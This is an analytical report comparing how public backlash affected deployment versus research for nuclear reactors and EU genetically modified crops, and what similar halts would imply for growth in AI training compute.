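# Public backlash that stops deployment but not research, and what it implies for AI scaling trends

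## What it means to stop deployment but not research

Public opposition has several times halted the commercial use of a technology while scientists kept working on it and other countries kept using it. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are the usual examples. In the United States and several European countries, orders for new reactors largely stopped in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Government laboratories continued to study reactor designs, and France, Japan and later China continued to build reactors. The European Union has approved almost no modified crop for planting since the late 1990s, but European laboratories still make such plants, and farmers in North and South America grow them over very large areas.

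The same split between deployment and research could matter for AI. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident, and voters and legislators turn on the industry. Companies might have to withdraw their products but keep training larger models for their own use, in which case the backlash would slow only the sale of AI. Or losing customers might also leave them with less money for training, which would slow AI development too.

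The historical claim has several parts, any of which could be false on its own. Public opposition must have stopped a technology that rising costs or weak demand would not have stopped anyway. Research must have continued at roughly its old scale, since a laboratory that stays open on half its former budget is no longer doing the same work. And a foreign programme makes up for the loss only if it advances the technology rather than repeating what others have already built.

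### Where research ends and deployment begins

Backlash here means organised public or political opposition to a technology, whether or not an accident prompted it. Deployment means putting a technology into commercial or public use. Research means all work that creates or improves the technology before it is sold, including demonstration plants, field trials and the training of AI models. A foreign programme is research or deployment of the same technology in a country where the backlash has not stopped it. A moratorium is a halt to permits, approvals or activity, usually intended to be temporary. A law may impose it, or officials may simply stop granting approval.

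The line between research and deployment is really a scale, and the three technologies pass along it in roughly comparable steps.

| Stage | Reactors | Modified crops | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study | Fuel and materials tests | New plants in a greenhouse | Experiments on small models |
| Demonstration or field trial | A prototype plant | Trial plots outdoors | A full-scale training run, then use inside the company |
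| First commercial unit | The first plant a utility buys | The first seed variety on sale | A paid release to a few customers |
| Mass use | A national fleet | Millions of hectares | A model open to anyone |

The middle rows are the hardest to classify. A prototype reactor may sell electricity, and a trial plot needs a permit and has neighbours, so opponents can fight it much as they would fight a commercial field. In AI, the hard case is internal use, where a developer uses its own model inside the company and may never sell it. This report does not count internal use as deployment because no customer is involved, though the model may be doing a great deal of work.

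Reactor programmes and AI developers also spend the most at different stages. A reactor programme spends most heavily on commercial plants, so stopping deployment immediately stops most construction. A frontier laboratory (a company that trains models at or near the largest current scale) must pay for its biggest training run before it sells anything the run produces.

Some forms of AI deployment are also much easier to stop than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counted 95 notable models in 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. A developer can shut off an API, but it cannot recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Unrestricted downloads were the second most common kind of release in 2025.

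### Training compute and its growth

Training a language model means running text through it and adjusting its weights, also called parameters, after each error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. A rule of thumb gives the count for most language models as six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or part of a word. The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a large public database of AI models, works through the example of Meta's Llama 2-70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text:

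6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch also estimates the compute by multiplying the hours the chips ran by the speed they actually reached, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. For scale, an ordinary laptop would need about 30 million years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, competes with training for the same chips. Epoch's Josh You estimated, as Transformer reports, that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a single training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about half of them for three months. So a collapse in sales would free chips for training, but it would also cut the income that pays for chips.

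Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising roughly 10,000-fold over the period. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for the annual growth rate.

That series tracks the largest models, which are not always the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to the projections Epoch AI used. This spending can rise while training compute falls because training compute counts only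 the final run, not the experiments that lead up to it. A laboratory that gave up giant runs after an accident but kept experimenting would therefore look stalled if judged by training compute, even though its research spending would show that work continued.

Training compute figures for recent closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, are also poor. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers disclose, requires training compute to only one significant figure, according to *What Carries Forward?* (2026). Few companies disclose even that much, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists training compute among four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque. In the sample of 62 systems in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), all 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed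 ones had none.

Outsiders fill some of the gap by estimating compute from test scores. They plot scores against compute for models where they know both, then read a closed model's compute off the curve. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* reports that when Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The report gives no figure for o3, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, only a judgement that each probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI models* labels its least certain entries "speculative", meaning that the true figure could be 30 times larger or smaller.

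When growth is 5 times a year, an error of a factor of 2.2 equals about six months of growth, and an error of a factor of 30 equals about two years. A six-month halt at one laboratory could therefore fall within the error of a single estimate.

Spending offers a rough check on whether the trend has continued despite the loss of disclosure. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying these rates implies that total computing is growing about sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI. Those totals include inference, so they are consistent with fivefold annual growth in training compute but don't confirm it.

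### Delay, slope change and ceiling

An interruption can affect a quantity that grows by a constant factor each year in one of three ways. It can cause a delay, where growth stops for a while and then resumes at its old rate. It can change the slope, so that growth continues but is permanently slower. Or it can impose a ceiling that the quantity does not pass.

For a delay the arithmetic is short. Let training compute grow by a factor g each year. After n years without interruption it stands at gⁿ times its starting level. If a halt takes t years out of that period, it has had only n − t years in which to grow and stands at gⁿ⁻ᵗ. Dividing one by the other gives the loss:

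gⁿ ÷ gⁿ⁻ᵗ = gᵗ

The result does not depend on n, so the proportional gap stays constant. With g = 5, a 12-month halt leaves training compute 5 times lower at every later date than it would have been, even though the growth rate fully recovers. Across Epoch's interval for g, compute is 4 to 6 times lower. A one-month halt at g = 5 lowers compute by about 13%. Every later milestone arrives late by exactly the length of the halt, so the fivefold loss amounts to a 12-month delay.

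By contrast, a lower growth rate opens a gap that starts small and compounds. If growth falls from g to s times a year, training compute after n years is (g ÷ s)ⁿ times lower than on the old trend. The table shows how many times lower it would be under a one-year halt, a fall in growth from 5 to 2.5 times a year, and a ceiling at today's level.

| Years after the backlash | 12-month halt | Growth falls to 2.5× a year | Ceiling |
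|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 125 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 3,125 |

After one year, the halt and the ceiling are identical, and nobody can tell them apart until growth resumes or fails to. A moratorium described as temporary may turn out to be either. The slope change has the smallest effect after one year, but its effect exceeds that of the one-year halt during the third year.

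The delay formula assumes that everything supporting the training run stops too. If chip production and construction continue through the halt, a laboratory that resumes will have more machines than when it stopped, and it can jump part or perhaps all of the way back to the earlier trend line. Writers on AI call this hardware overhang. In 2025, Epoch AI described a mild version that involved no backlash. Growth in training runs had slowed while construction continued, so training compute "could come back with a vengeance". AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for the same pattern elsewhere, out of concern that a pause in AI might end in a sudden spurt. The version on the forum LessWrong, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, concluded that overhang is uncommon, with land speed records a partial exception. That is some reason to treat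 gᵗ as the default, but it is a weaker reason for AI than for most technologies, because a chip that one customer leaves idle can serve another in the meantime and be ready for training later.

Growth in training compute would eventually slow even without a backlash. According to Epoch AI, training compute has been growing by a factor of 5 a year, while the computing power of new chips sold grows by a factor of only 2.5. Training compute can't keep growing faster than the chip supply indefinitely. Part of the difference has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI's *Longest training run* projects will reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also forecasts a slowdown, because adding computing capacity takes increasingly long. If an accident in 2027 were followed by slower growth in 2028, people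 would blame the accident whether or not it caused the slowdown.

Even with good data, it is hard to tell what kind of break a trend has had. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data to May 2024, found that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year. It compared an unbroken trend with one that changes slope and one that jumps suddenly in level, using a score that falls with closer fit and rises with complexity, so lower is better. The unbroken trend scored 222, the slope change 202 and the jump 203, which is clear evidence of a break but not of which kind. Including two game-playing systems that Epoch had excluded as outliers gave the jump the better score. The date of the break was also uncertain, with an 80% interval of almost three years, from October 2016 to August 2019.

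### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The dates of reactor orders, crop approvals and research budgets show what stopped first and what continued, but not what would have happened without the public backlash. Most of the argument about reactors is over that second question, because costs were rising at the same time.

Statistical studies compare firms, regions or designs affected by an accident with similar ones that were not, and measure how costs or inventions changed afterwards. Their reliability depends on how similar the two groups were. Comparisons across more technologies address a different problem. Reactors and crops became the standard examples partly because they fit the pattern of deployment stopping while research continued, so a fair sample also has to include technologies whose research stopped along with their use.

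No such episode has yet run its course in AI, so the evidence concerns the ways a backlash could affect training. Sales help to pay for training, so it matters how much of the money comes from customers and how much from investors who expect customers later. Developers have withheld products and paused training runs, which shows how quickly a company can stop and restart, though a pause that a company chooses is a weak guide to one that a government imposes. Local opposition to data centres matters because it could disrupt training without affecting sales. The distribution of chips among firms and countries affects who could continue if one of them stopped, though those with chips might not be willing to use them after an accident.

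## Nuclear reactors: orders, foreign building and research budgets

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which began on 28 March 1979 when a reactor lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The figures in the table come from the US Energy Information Administration's statistical yearbook, *Annual Energy Review 2003*. An order here means a utility or government agency ordering a reactor and its steam equipment, which can happen years before construction begins.

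| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Operable units at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–64 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 15 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 13 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 17 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
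| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1983–95 | 0 | 23 | 109 |

Reactor orders peaked at 42 in 1973 and fell to 2 by 1978. From 1975 to 1978, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, according to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011). So the last order of that era to produce a working plant came more than five years before the Three Mile Island accident.

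Most of the cancellations came after the accident, though. Hultman and Koomey (2013) put the share that came before it at 40%, and the government's table gives 53 of 124, or 43%. The accident could have influenced the other 71 cancellations, 48 of them between 1979 and 1982.

### Why the orders stopped

Utilities had planned for demand to grow faster than it did. Koomey and Hultman report that electricity use grew by about 7% a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s, then by about 3% from the late 1970s. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, published soon after the accident, reports that the average time to build a plant rose from about seven years in 1970 to twelve by the end of the decade. Over twelve years, growth of 7% multiplies demand by 2.25, and growth of 3% multiplies it by 1.43. A utility that had started building for the higher figure would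 end up with far more capacity than it needed.

Utilities had surplus capacity well before 1979. They usually aim for a reserve margin (capacity beyond peak demand) of 15–20%, but the national margin reached 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and it stayed between 30% and 41% through 1984. Borrowing also became very expensive, with interest rates peaking near 20% between 1979 and 1981. This mattered for nuclear power because most of its cost is in building the plant. Some builders had begun work with as little as 10% of the design finished. A 1978 law also opened the electricity market to independent producers, so utilities could avoid building plants at all.

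Regulation is harder to judge as a cause, because public opposition could have worked through it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of countries that rejected nuclear power, reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. It attributes this to increasingly strict safety rules from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and above all to rules that changed during construction. Koomey and Hultman object that costs also escalated in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

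That objection counts against the accident as the main cause, but much less against organised opposition, which began before it. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. According to Brookings (2016), India's acquisition of nuclear weapons technology in the 1970s strengthened opponents who saw nuclear power and nuclear weapons as directly related. AI Impacts could not determine whether activists brought about the stricter rules or the regulator had no reason to care whether anyone built reactors, and the order figures don't show which explanation is right.

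Brookings nonetheless calls Three Mile Island a watershed because it convinced much of the public that reactors were too complex to run safely. The accident could not have caused the earlier fall in orders, but it could have kept orders at zero after interest rates came down. It certainly affected plants already under construction. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how the regulator tightened inspection and operator training between 1979 and 1985, while also trying to streamline licensing. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules added cost and delay to those plants, but doubt that new orders would have followed without the accident.

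Most plants that were already running, or close to it, stayed in operation or went on to open. The United States had 69 operable reactors at the end of 1979 and 112 at the end of 1990. Nuclear output rose from 255 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to 780 billion in 2002, partly because operators learned to keep their plants running for more of the year, which raised average output from 58% to 90% of the theoretical maximum. Even the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, according to Physics Today.

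The Shoreham plant in New York is the clearest exception. It took 12 years and $4.2 billion to build, according to Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*. State and county officials refused to help plan an evacuation. Shoreham received its full operating licence in April 1989, and its owner shut it two months later without putting it into regular service. Opposition alone stopped a finished plant, which is far more direct evidence of backlash than the fall in orders.

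### What Chernobyl and Fukushima stopped

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 ended nuclear power in Italy. In a 1987 referendum, 70–80% of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions, and Italy had closed its four plants by 1990, AI Impacts reports. Elsewhere the effects were weaker or slower. Ukraine's parliament imposed a moratorium on new reactors in 1990, then lifted it in 1993 when the country was short of electricity, and the last of Chernobyl's surviving reactors ran until 2000. Lithuania ran Chernobyl-type reactors until 2009 and closed them as a condition of joining the European Union. In West Germany no construction had started since 1982, so there was little left to stop. France continued its programme. Ten years after the accident the world had 442 working reactors in 30 countries but only 36 under construction, according to the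 Belfer Center's *Nuclear Energy Fission and Fusion*.

The meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant, caused by an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011, led to the closure of many more working reactors. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. It took all the undestroyed ones out of service and had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last in April 2023. It had adopted a gradual phase-out around 2000, which a later government reversed, so Fukushima revived an earlier policy. Italy had been planning to build reactors again until 94% of voters rejected the idea in a 2011 referendum. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In South Korea, the nuclear share of electricity stalled at about 30%, which AI Impacts attributes partly to Fukushima and partly to a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts. World nuclear output fell sharply in 2011 and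 2012, but it had already been falling for five years, according to the *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. Output has since recovered and set a record of 2,702 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025.

### The countries that kept building

France began its main programme in 1974, after the oil crisis, and the government announced it without a public or parliamentary debate. State-owned Électricité de France built 58 reactors of one broad type, connecting the last to the grid in 1999. France also had protesters, but they achieved much less than those in Germany or the United States. In 2025 reactors supplied 68.1% of French electricity, the highest share in the world, according to Infodujour's *Nucléaire : la France rattrapée par le climat, l'Ukraine par la guerre* (2026).

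Reactor building in France later slowed severely without an accident or a moratorium. Flamanville 3, the only reactor France has connected since 1999, joined the grid 18 years after work began and reached full power in December 2025. The government now plans six more at a cost of €72.8 billion, 41% above the 2021 estimate, with the first due in 2038.

Japan and South Korea kept building reactors steadily through the American halt and the Chernobyl accident. Japan's fleet had reached 54 reactors by 2011. South Korea opened its first in 1978 and had 26 by 2024. It is the only country in AI Impacts' comparison where construction costs did not rise. South Korea's government announced a phase-out in 2017, and the next government dropped it in 2022.

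Five days after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident, China's government suspended approvals of new reactors and ordered safety checks on existing ones, though work continued on reactors already under construction. It resumed approvals about 19 months later, in October 2012, at first only for coastal sites. But worldwide construction starts had still not returned to their pre-Fukushima level by 2025. The World Nuclear Association counts 11 that year, nine of them in China, and says that only 2009 and 2010 had more in the last 40 years. Cheaper alternatives and slower growth in demand may explain some of this, so the moratorium was at least a delay and perhaps something more lasting.

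China's nuclear programme has nevertheless become the main foreign one by a wide margin. China has 64 operable reactors and 37 under construction, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). The World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual survey by independent analysts, counted 104 reactors opened and 106 closed worldwide between 2006 and 2025, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія* (2026). China opened 53 and closed none, so the rest of the world had 55 more closures than openings.

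The International Energy Agency (IEA), a body of mostly wealthy countries that compiles energy statistics, reports in its *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) that 94% of the reactors begun in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. Leadership in the technology therefore moved along with construction, from the firms that sold reactors in the 1970s to firms in China and Russia. Most of the reactors those firms build are still pressurised-water reactors, which became the dominant type in the 1970s. The newer versions are larger and safer, but the foreign programmes have mostly continued the existing technology rather than replaced it.

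### Research budgets

The IEA's series on government energy budgets, which starts in 1974, is the longest international record of research spending. Greentech Lead's *IEA highlights steady growth in global public investment in clean energy innovation* reports that nuclear power received 76% of members' public energy research spending in 1974 and 21% in 2023. Those figures include fusion, so the share for fission, the process used in all power reactors, is lower. They also exclude China and Russia, which are not members.

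Nuclear's share of energy research spending fell, but nuclear spending would have held level if the total had grown 3.6-fold (76 ÷ 21) over the same years. According to Bloomberg's *Nuclear Is Out, Hydrogen Is In* (2023), the total doubled between 1974 and 1980, fell steadily for more than a decade as oil became cheap, and began to rise again after 2000. Unless nuclear's share rose while the total was shrinking, funding for nuclear research fell through the 1980s and early 1990s. Cheap oil hurt research on every kind of energy, however, so public opposition to reactors can't account for the whole decline.

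The nuclear share of federal energy research funding appears to have fallen in the United States too. Nuclear power received 48% of this money over 1948–2018 but only 37% over 1978–2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018). In White's (2018) chart of the same data, the share for 2009–2018 is 28.6%.

US federal funding for reactor research reached its low point in 1998, two decades after the last orders. William Magwood, a former Energy Department official, told Power Magazine that the Clinton administration began by cancelling one reactor programme after another. Only work on improved versions of existing reactors survived, and that ended around 1997, so in 1998, he said, "we actually had zero research dollars."

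A trade report from that year seems to contradict him. The department requested $361 million for nuclear research in fiscal 1999, an increase of $56.2 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *US DOE seeks increase in commercial R&D programme*, which implies a budget of about $305 million in 1998. Both accounts can be right if the $305 million paid for laboratories, staff and work other than new reactor research. A research programme may therefore keep its funding after it has stopped producing anything new.

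American research funding did recover. In 1997 a panel of presidential advisers recommended keeping nuclear power as an option, and the administration proposed $24 million for a new research programme (Department of Energy, 1998). The recovery later spread well beyond the United States. *Public Energy RD&D Budgets for IEA Members Increased in 2021* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, found that annual nuclear budgets across the IEA's members rose by about $1.5 billion between 2016 and 2021. In Japan, nuclear power's share of public energy research fell from 69% to 36% over about 20 years, according to Modern Power Systems, but remained large even after Fukushima. American funding still depends on politics. For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed cutting the Office of Nuclear Energy by 25%, which the advocacy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance compared with the cuts of the 1990s.

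Military reactor work continued throughout. The US Navy's reactor programme has its own budget, which included about $2 billion a year from the Energy Department in the early 2020s, and has kept designing reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers. Its newest submarine reactors run for more than 30 years without new fuel. The programme also managed the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which it converted in the mid-1970s to test a core that could breed new fuel in an ordinary water-cooled reactor. The test continued through the Three Mile Island accident and ended in 1982. The navy's research was much steadier than civilian research, probably because the navy did not need utilities to order reactors or the public to accept a plant nearby.

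### Demonstration plants

Demonstration reactors fared worse than laboratory work. Most of the large ones were breeders, which produce more fuel than they use by turning common uranium into plutonium. The main one planned in the United States was the Clinch River plant in Tennessee. President Carter tried to stop it in 1977, fearing that trade in plutonium would help other countries build bombs. President Reagan revived it, but by then the estimated cost had risen from about $400 million to several billion, and Congress ended its funding in October 1983.

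The Integral Fast Reactor, a design that would recycle its own fuel on site, succeeded it as the main American breeder project. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory developed it around a small reactor in Idaho that had been running since the 1960s. In April 1986, three weeks before Chernobyl, they switched off the Idaho reactor's cooling pumps with the automatic shutdown disabled, and the reactor shut itself down without damage. Congress still ended the project in 1994, even though the test had produced the kind of safety result that critics of reactors had been asking for.

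Those cuts had fiscal as well as anti-nuclear motives. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described "an unlikely coalition of environmentalists and fiscal conservatives" that had formed to end reactor research. The fiscal conservatives complained that as much as $30 billion of federal money since 1942 had lately brought little economic benefit. Dana Rohrabacher, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on energy, called some of the programmes "corporate and white-coat welfare".

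Falling uranium prices made that case easier to argue. Breeders are meant to save uranium, and the average price American plants paid domestic suppliers fell from $34.65 a pound in 1981 to $10.30 in 1994, according to the Energy Information Administration. Uranium was cheap partly because utilities had cancelled so many of the reactors that would have used it. The halt in orders therefore weakened the economic case for the most ambitious research, separately from any fear of radiation.

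Other countries abandoned breeders as well. Germany finished one at Kalkar in 1985, never loaded it with fuel and gave it up in 1991. France decided in 1997 to close Superphénix, the largest ever built, and Japan did the same with Monju in 2016. Like commercial plants, these breeders depended on local permission, large budgets and a political majority that would last for decades, while laboratory research depended on all three much less.

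Some of the demonstration work continued in other countries. Russia has run two large breeder reactors for years, and India has been building a prototype continuously for more than a decade. In 2021, China connected a gas-cooled reactor to its grid that uses fuel balls about the size of billiard balls, a concept German engineers had tested from the 1960s to the 1980s. This is the best evidence in the nuclear record that a foreign programme can advance a technology after its original developers stop, although it took more than 30 years.

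Meanwhile, American researchers had funding but no new type of reactor ready to sell. A 2017 study led by Ahmed Abdulla of the University of California, San Diego, found that the government had spent more than $2 billion on new types of reactor without getting any of them close to ready, Katwala reports in *Progress on advanced nuclear fission reactors is stalling, say experts*. Much of the budget had gone to maintaining research facilities that mostly served other programmes, many of them military, according to IOP Publishing's *Analysis highlights failings in US's advanced nuclear program*. The National Academies blame repeated starts and stops as administrations changed, but credit the programme with partial successes, especially in fuel. Over $1 billion has gone into advanced fuels since 2003, and one of them is now the choice of many developers of new reactors. Research therefore continued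 to advance components that a laboratory could develop alone.

### The record to 2026

The World Nuclear Association counted 79 reactors under construction on 16 October 2026, the most since the 1986 Chernobyl accident, according to the Turkish news site Yeni Alanya's *Yapay zeka veri merkezleri nükleer inşaatı rekor kırdı* (2026). China had 38 of them, India 8, Russia 7, and South Korea and Türkiye 4 each. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report, which uses stricter criteria, listed 73 in July. The IEA put the capacity under construction in July at nearly 90 gigawatts across 17 countries, the highest in more than 35 years, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Among Over 50 Countries Eyeing Nuclear Power Development* (2026).

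Several European governments are reconsidering their decisions against nuclear power. Italy is drafting a law to allow new plants, and Sweden and Belgium are reviewing their phase-outs. Belgium's change came too late to prevent the closure of three reactors in 2025. The World Nuclear Association attributes four of that year's seven reactor closures worldwide to political decisions.

In the United States, the revival has mostly consisted of funding and restarts. Utilities have begun and finished only two reactors since 1978, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024. The Status Report, as quoted in The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*, lists the country among those that had recently completed their last construction project. In October 2025, Westinghouse and its owners, Brookfield and Cameco, announced a partnership worth at least $80 billion to build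 more reactors, though this is not yet an order as defined in the table above. In 2022, Congress had already offered tax credits of up to 30% of the cost of new plants, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

Restarting a closed plant is quicker than building a new one. Holtec bought the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to dismantle it, but in 2025 won federal permission to return it to operating status. Constellation plans to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island and sell its electricity to Microsoft.

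The reactor record most strongly supports the claim that building continues abroad despite a backlash. No accident stopped building everywhere, and the countries that continued eventually led the industry. The evidence that backlash stopped American deployment is weaker, because orders had collapsed for economic reasons before the Three Mile Island accident, and it is unclear whether opposition shaped the rules that raised costs. Laboratory and naval research outlasted the orders, but large civilian demonstration plants did not, and American research on new reactors nearly stopped about 20 years after utilities stopped buying them. The laboratories were still open in 1985, so it would have been too early to conclude then that research was safe.

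## Genetically modified crops: approvals, field trials and planting abroad

Europe turned against genetically modified crops, and EU governments stopped approving new ones in 1998, although none had caused a known disaster by then. Scientists make these crops by altering a plant's DNA in the laboratory, and most of those on sale either survive a weedkiller or produce a protein that kills insects. In an Effective Altruism Forum post comparing several protest movements, Charlie writes that campaigners had been organising since the 1980s and were therefore ready to exploit the controversies of 1997 and 1998.

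Cost is a much weaker rival explanation here than it was for reactors, because farmers elsewhere were adopting the same seeds quickly. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) gives a world area of 58.7 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2002. The EU then had about 25,000 hectares of insect-resistant maize in Spain and very little else. European shoppers' reluctance to eat the crops weakened demand, but it is hard to separate that reluctance from the backlash because campaigners were working to produce it.

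### How approvals stopped

Under the EU's 1990 rules, a company that wanted to sell a genetically modified crop applied to one national government, which assessed the risks and passed the file to the others. Approval opened the whole EU market (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2010), so a sceptical government had reason to fight applications made in other countries.

If governments disagreed, the application went to a vote in which larger countries had more votes and approval needed 62 out of 87. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend approvals until the EU had stricter rules, including on labelling and on tracing products through the food chain. Those five countries had 30 votes, and 26 were enough to block. The last approval had come in October 1998, so the moratorium is usually dated from then. It was a de facto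 moratorium because it was not set out in any law. The Commission could have approved crops when the governments deadlocked, but it chose not to.

The governments seem to have been following public opinion. A 2002 poll of about 16,500 people found the most opposition in the countries that backed the moratorium, according to *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*, from the EU's research news service, CORDIS. The poll came three years after the ministers' declaration, so the governments could have influenced opinion too. But support for modified crops had already fallen between 1996 and 1999 in every EU country except Spain and Austria, as Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003) reports. Charlie, who has taken part in protests about AI, estimates that protests raised the probability of the moratorium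 by 30 to 50 percentage points. This is a rough judgement based on a few hours of research per case.

The EU rewrote its rules between 2001 and 2003. Under the new rules, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, the Commission proposes a decision and the governments vote on it. They rarely reach the required majority for or against, so the Commission usually decides. In May 2004 it approved a modified sweetcorn for import as food, which ended the moratorium, at least for imports.

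### The trade ruling and the national opt-outs

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in September 2006 that the EU had operated a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay" in its approval procedures. It found such delay for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. The panel also ruled against six governments' bans on crops the EU had already approved, because the bans were not based on adequate risk assessments.

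The panel objected to the EU's delay in processing applications. It did not decide whether modified crops were safe, or whether the EU could require approval before sale. A government can comply with such a ruling by processing applications without ever allowing much planting. The EU had already resumed approvals two years earlier. Canada settled its part of the dispute in 2009 and Argentina in 2010.

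A 2015 EU directive allowed national governments to ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land-use planning. By October of that year, 17 of the 28 member states had opted out for their whole territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom had done so for some regions. Supporters had hoped that countries with the power to ban crops at home would stop obstructing approvals elsewhere, but the opt-outs did not lead to a series of new approvals for growing. The developers of an insect-resistant maize known as 1507 had applied in 2001 for permission to sell it to European farmers, and they were still waiting when the directive was introduced.

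### Crops approved for growing and for import

The EU approves modified crops for growing and for import separately, which makes counts of approved crops confusing. In early 2012 EU farmers could legally grow only two, according to Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe*. These were MON810, an insect-resistant maize from the American company Monsanto, and Amflora, an industrial starch potato from the German chemical company BASF. An EU court annulled Amflora's approval in 2013, leaving MON810 as the only modified crop approved for growing.

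The import list is far longer. According to the *Final report* (2015) of PRESTO, a project to coordinate European research on genetically modified organisms, the European Food Safety Authority's register contained 59 such organisms in 2015, most of them plants. The Commission has since added many more, nearly all for food and animal feed. PRESTO also observes that European governments have been cautious mainly about cultivation. Although the EU keeps the technology out of its own fields, its livestock eat large quantities of imported modified soya, so it continues to pay foreign farmers, and indirectly the companies that sell them seed, to use it.

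### Field trials

The moratorium covered commercial approvals and left outdoor trials legal. Developers had to notify the government of the country where they planned each trial and get permission to hold it. A new crop takes 8–12 years to develop, according to Lheureux and Menrad, and trials supply a core part of the safety evidence regulators require.

Notifications fell steeply anyway. The figures for 1997, 2002 and 2007 come from the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2016). The other two come from *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, the campaign site GMWatch's copy of a *Nature Biotechnology* article.

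| Year | EU trial notifications | Commercial approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 264 | Open |
| 1998 | 254 | Last approval in October |
| 2001 | 61 | Moratorium |
| 2002 | 56 | Moratorium; new trial rules from October |
| 2007 | 111 | Open again, mostly for imports |

Compilers' counts differ slightly, and some include modified organisms other than plants, but they all show a fall of about the same size. Work in the fields probably declined more slowly than notifications did, because a notification covered 2.6 years on average and trials announced in 1998 could continue well into the moratorium.

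Field trials did not fall in the same way in the United States, where authorities approved a record 1,141 in 2002, the year of the EU's low point. The US and EU trends are comparable, even though American developers must notify every year, which prevents a direct comparison of the totals. Trials of plants with altered nutrients or industrial uses did become less common in both places, which Lheureux and Menrad attribute to the difficulty of developing and selling them. Europe would probably have lost some of that work even without a backlash.

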